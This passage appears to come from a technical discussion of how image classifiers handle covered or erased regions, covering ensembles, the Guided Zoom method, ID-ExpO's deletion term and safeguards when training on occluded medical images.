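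None of this measures how well a classifier copes when part of the image is covered, and a classifier with a larger sufficient region can even cope less well. C, for example, needs 40 patches and fails when one is covered. Scattered missing pixels are also easier to fill in from their neighbours than a patch hidden by a sticker.

A better argument for ensembles is that their members may rely on different regions. Suppose five versions of A rely on five different blocks. Their average changes the label only when three blocks are covered, so covering one is no longer enough. But if all five learned the same watermark from the training data, removing it would make all five misclassify the image.

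A more deliberate way to spread the evidence is to erase the strongest part and look for the next. *Guided Zoom* (2018) does this twice for each training image, then trains a second network on the three resulting patches of evidence to refine the first network's decisions. It was designed to tell similar categories apart, not to keep classifiers accurate when part of an image is covered. Training the classifier itself to recognise the object after each erasure would do the opposite of ID-ExpO's deletion term. However, if the map misses the decisive region, this method erases the wrong part, which may be why masks guided by Grad-CAM did less well than Greedy Cutout.

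Any training on covered images has to leave some real evidence visible. If a cover hides the only polyp in an image and the training label still says "polyp", the network can reduce its loss only by learning to guess from the surroundings. *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification* describes a safeguard from earlier research that trains the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about regions that contain only background.
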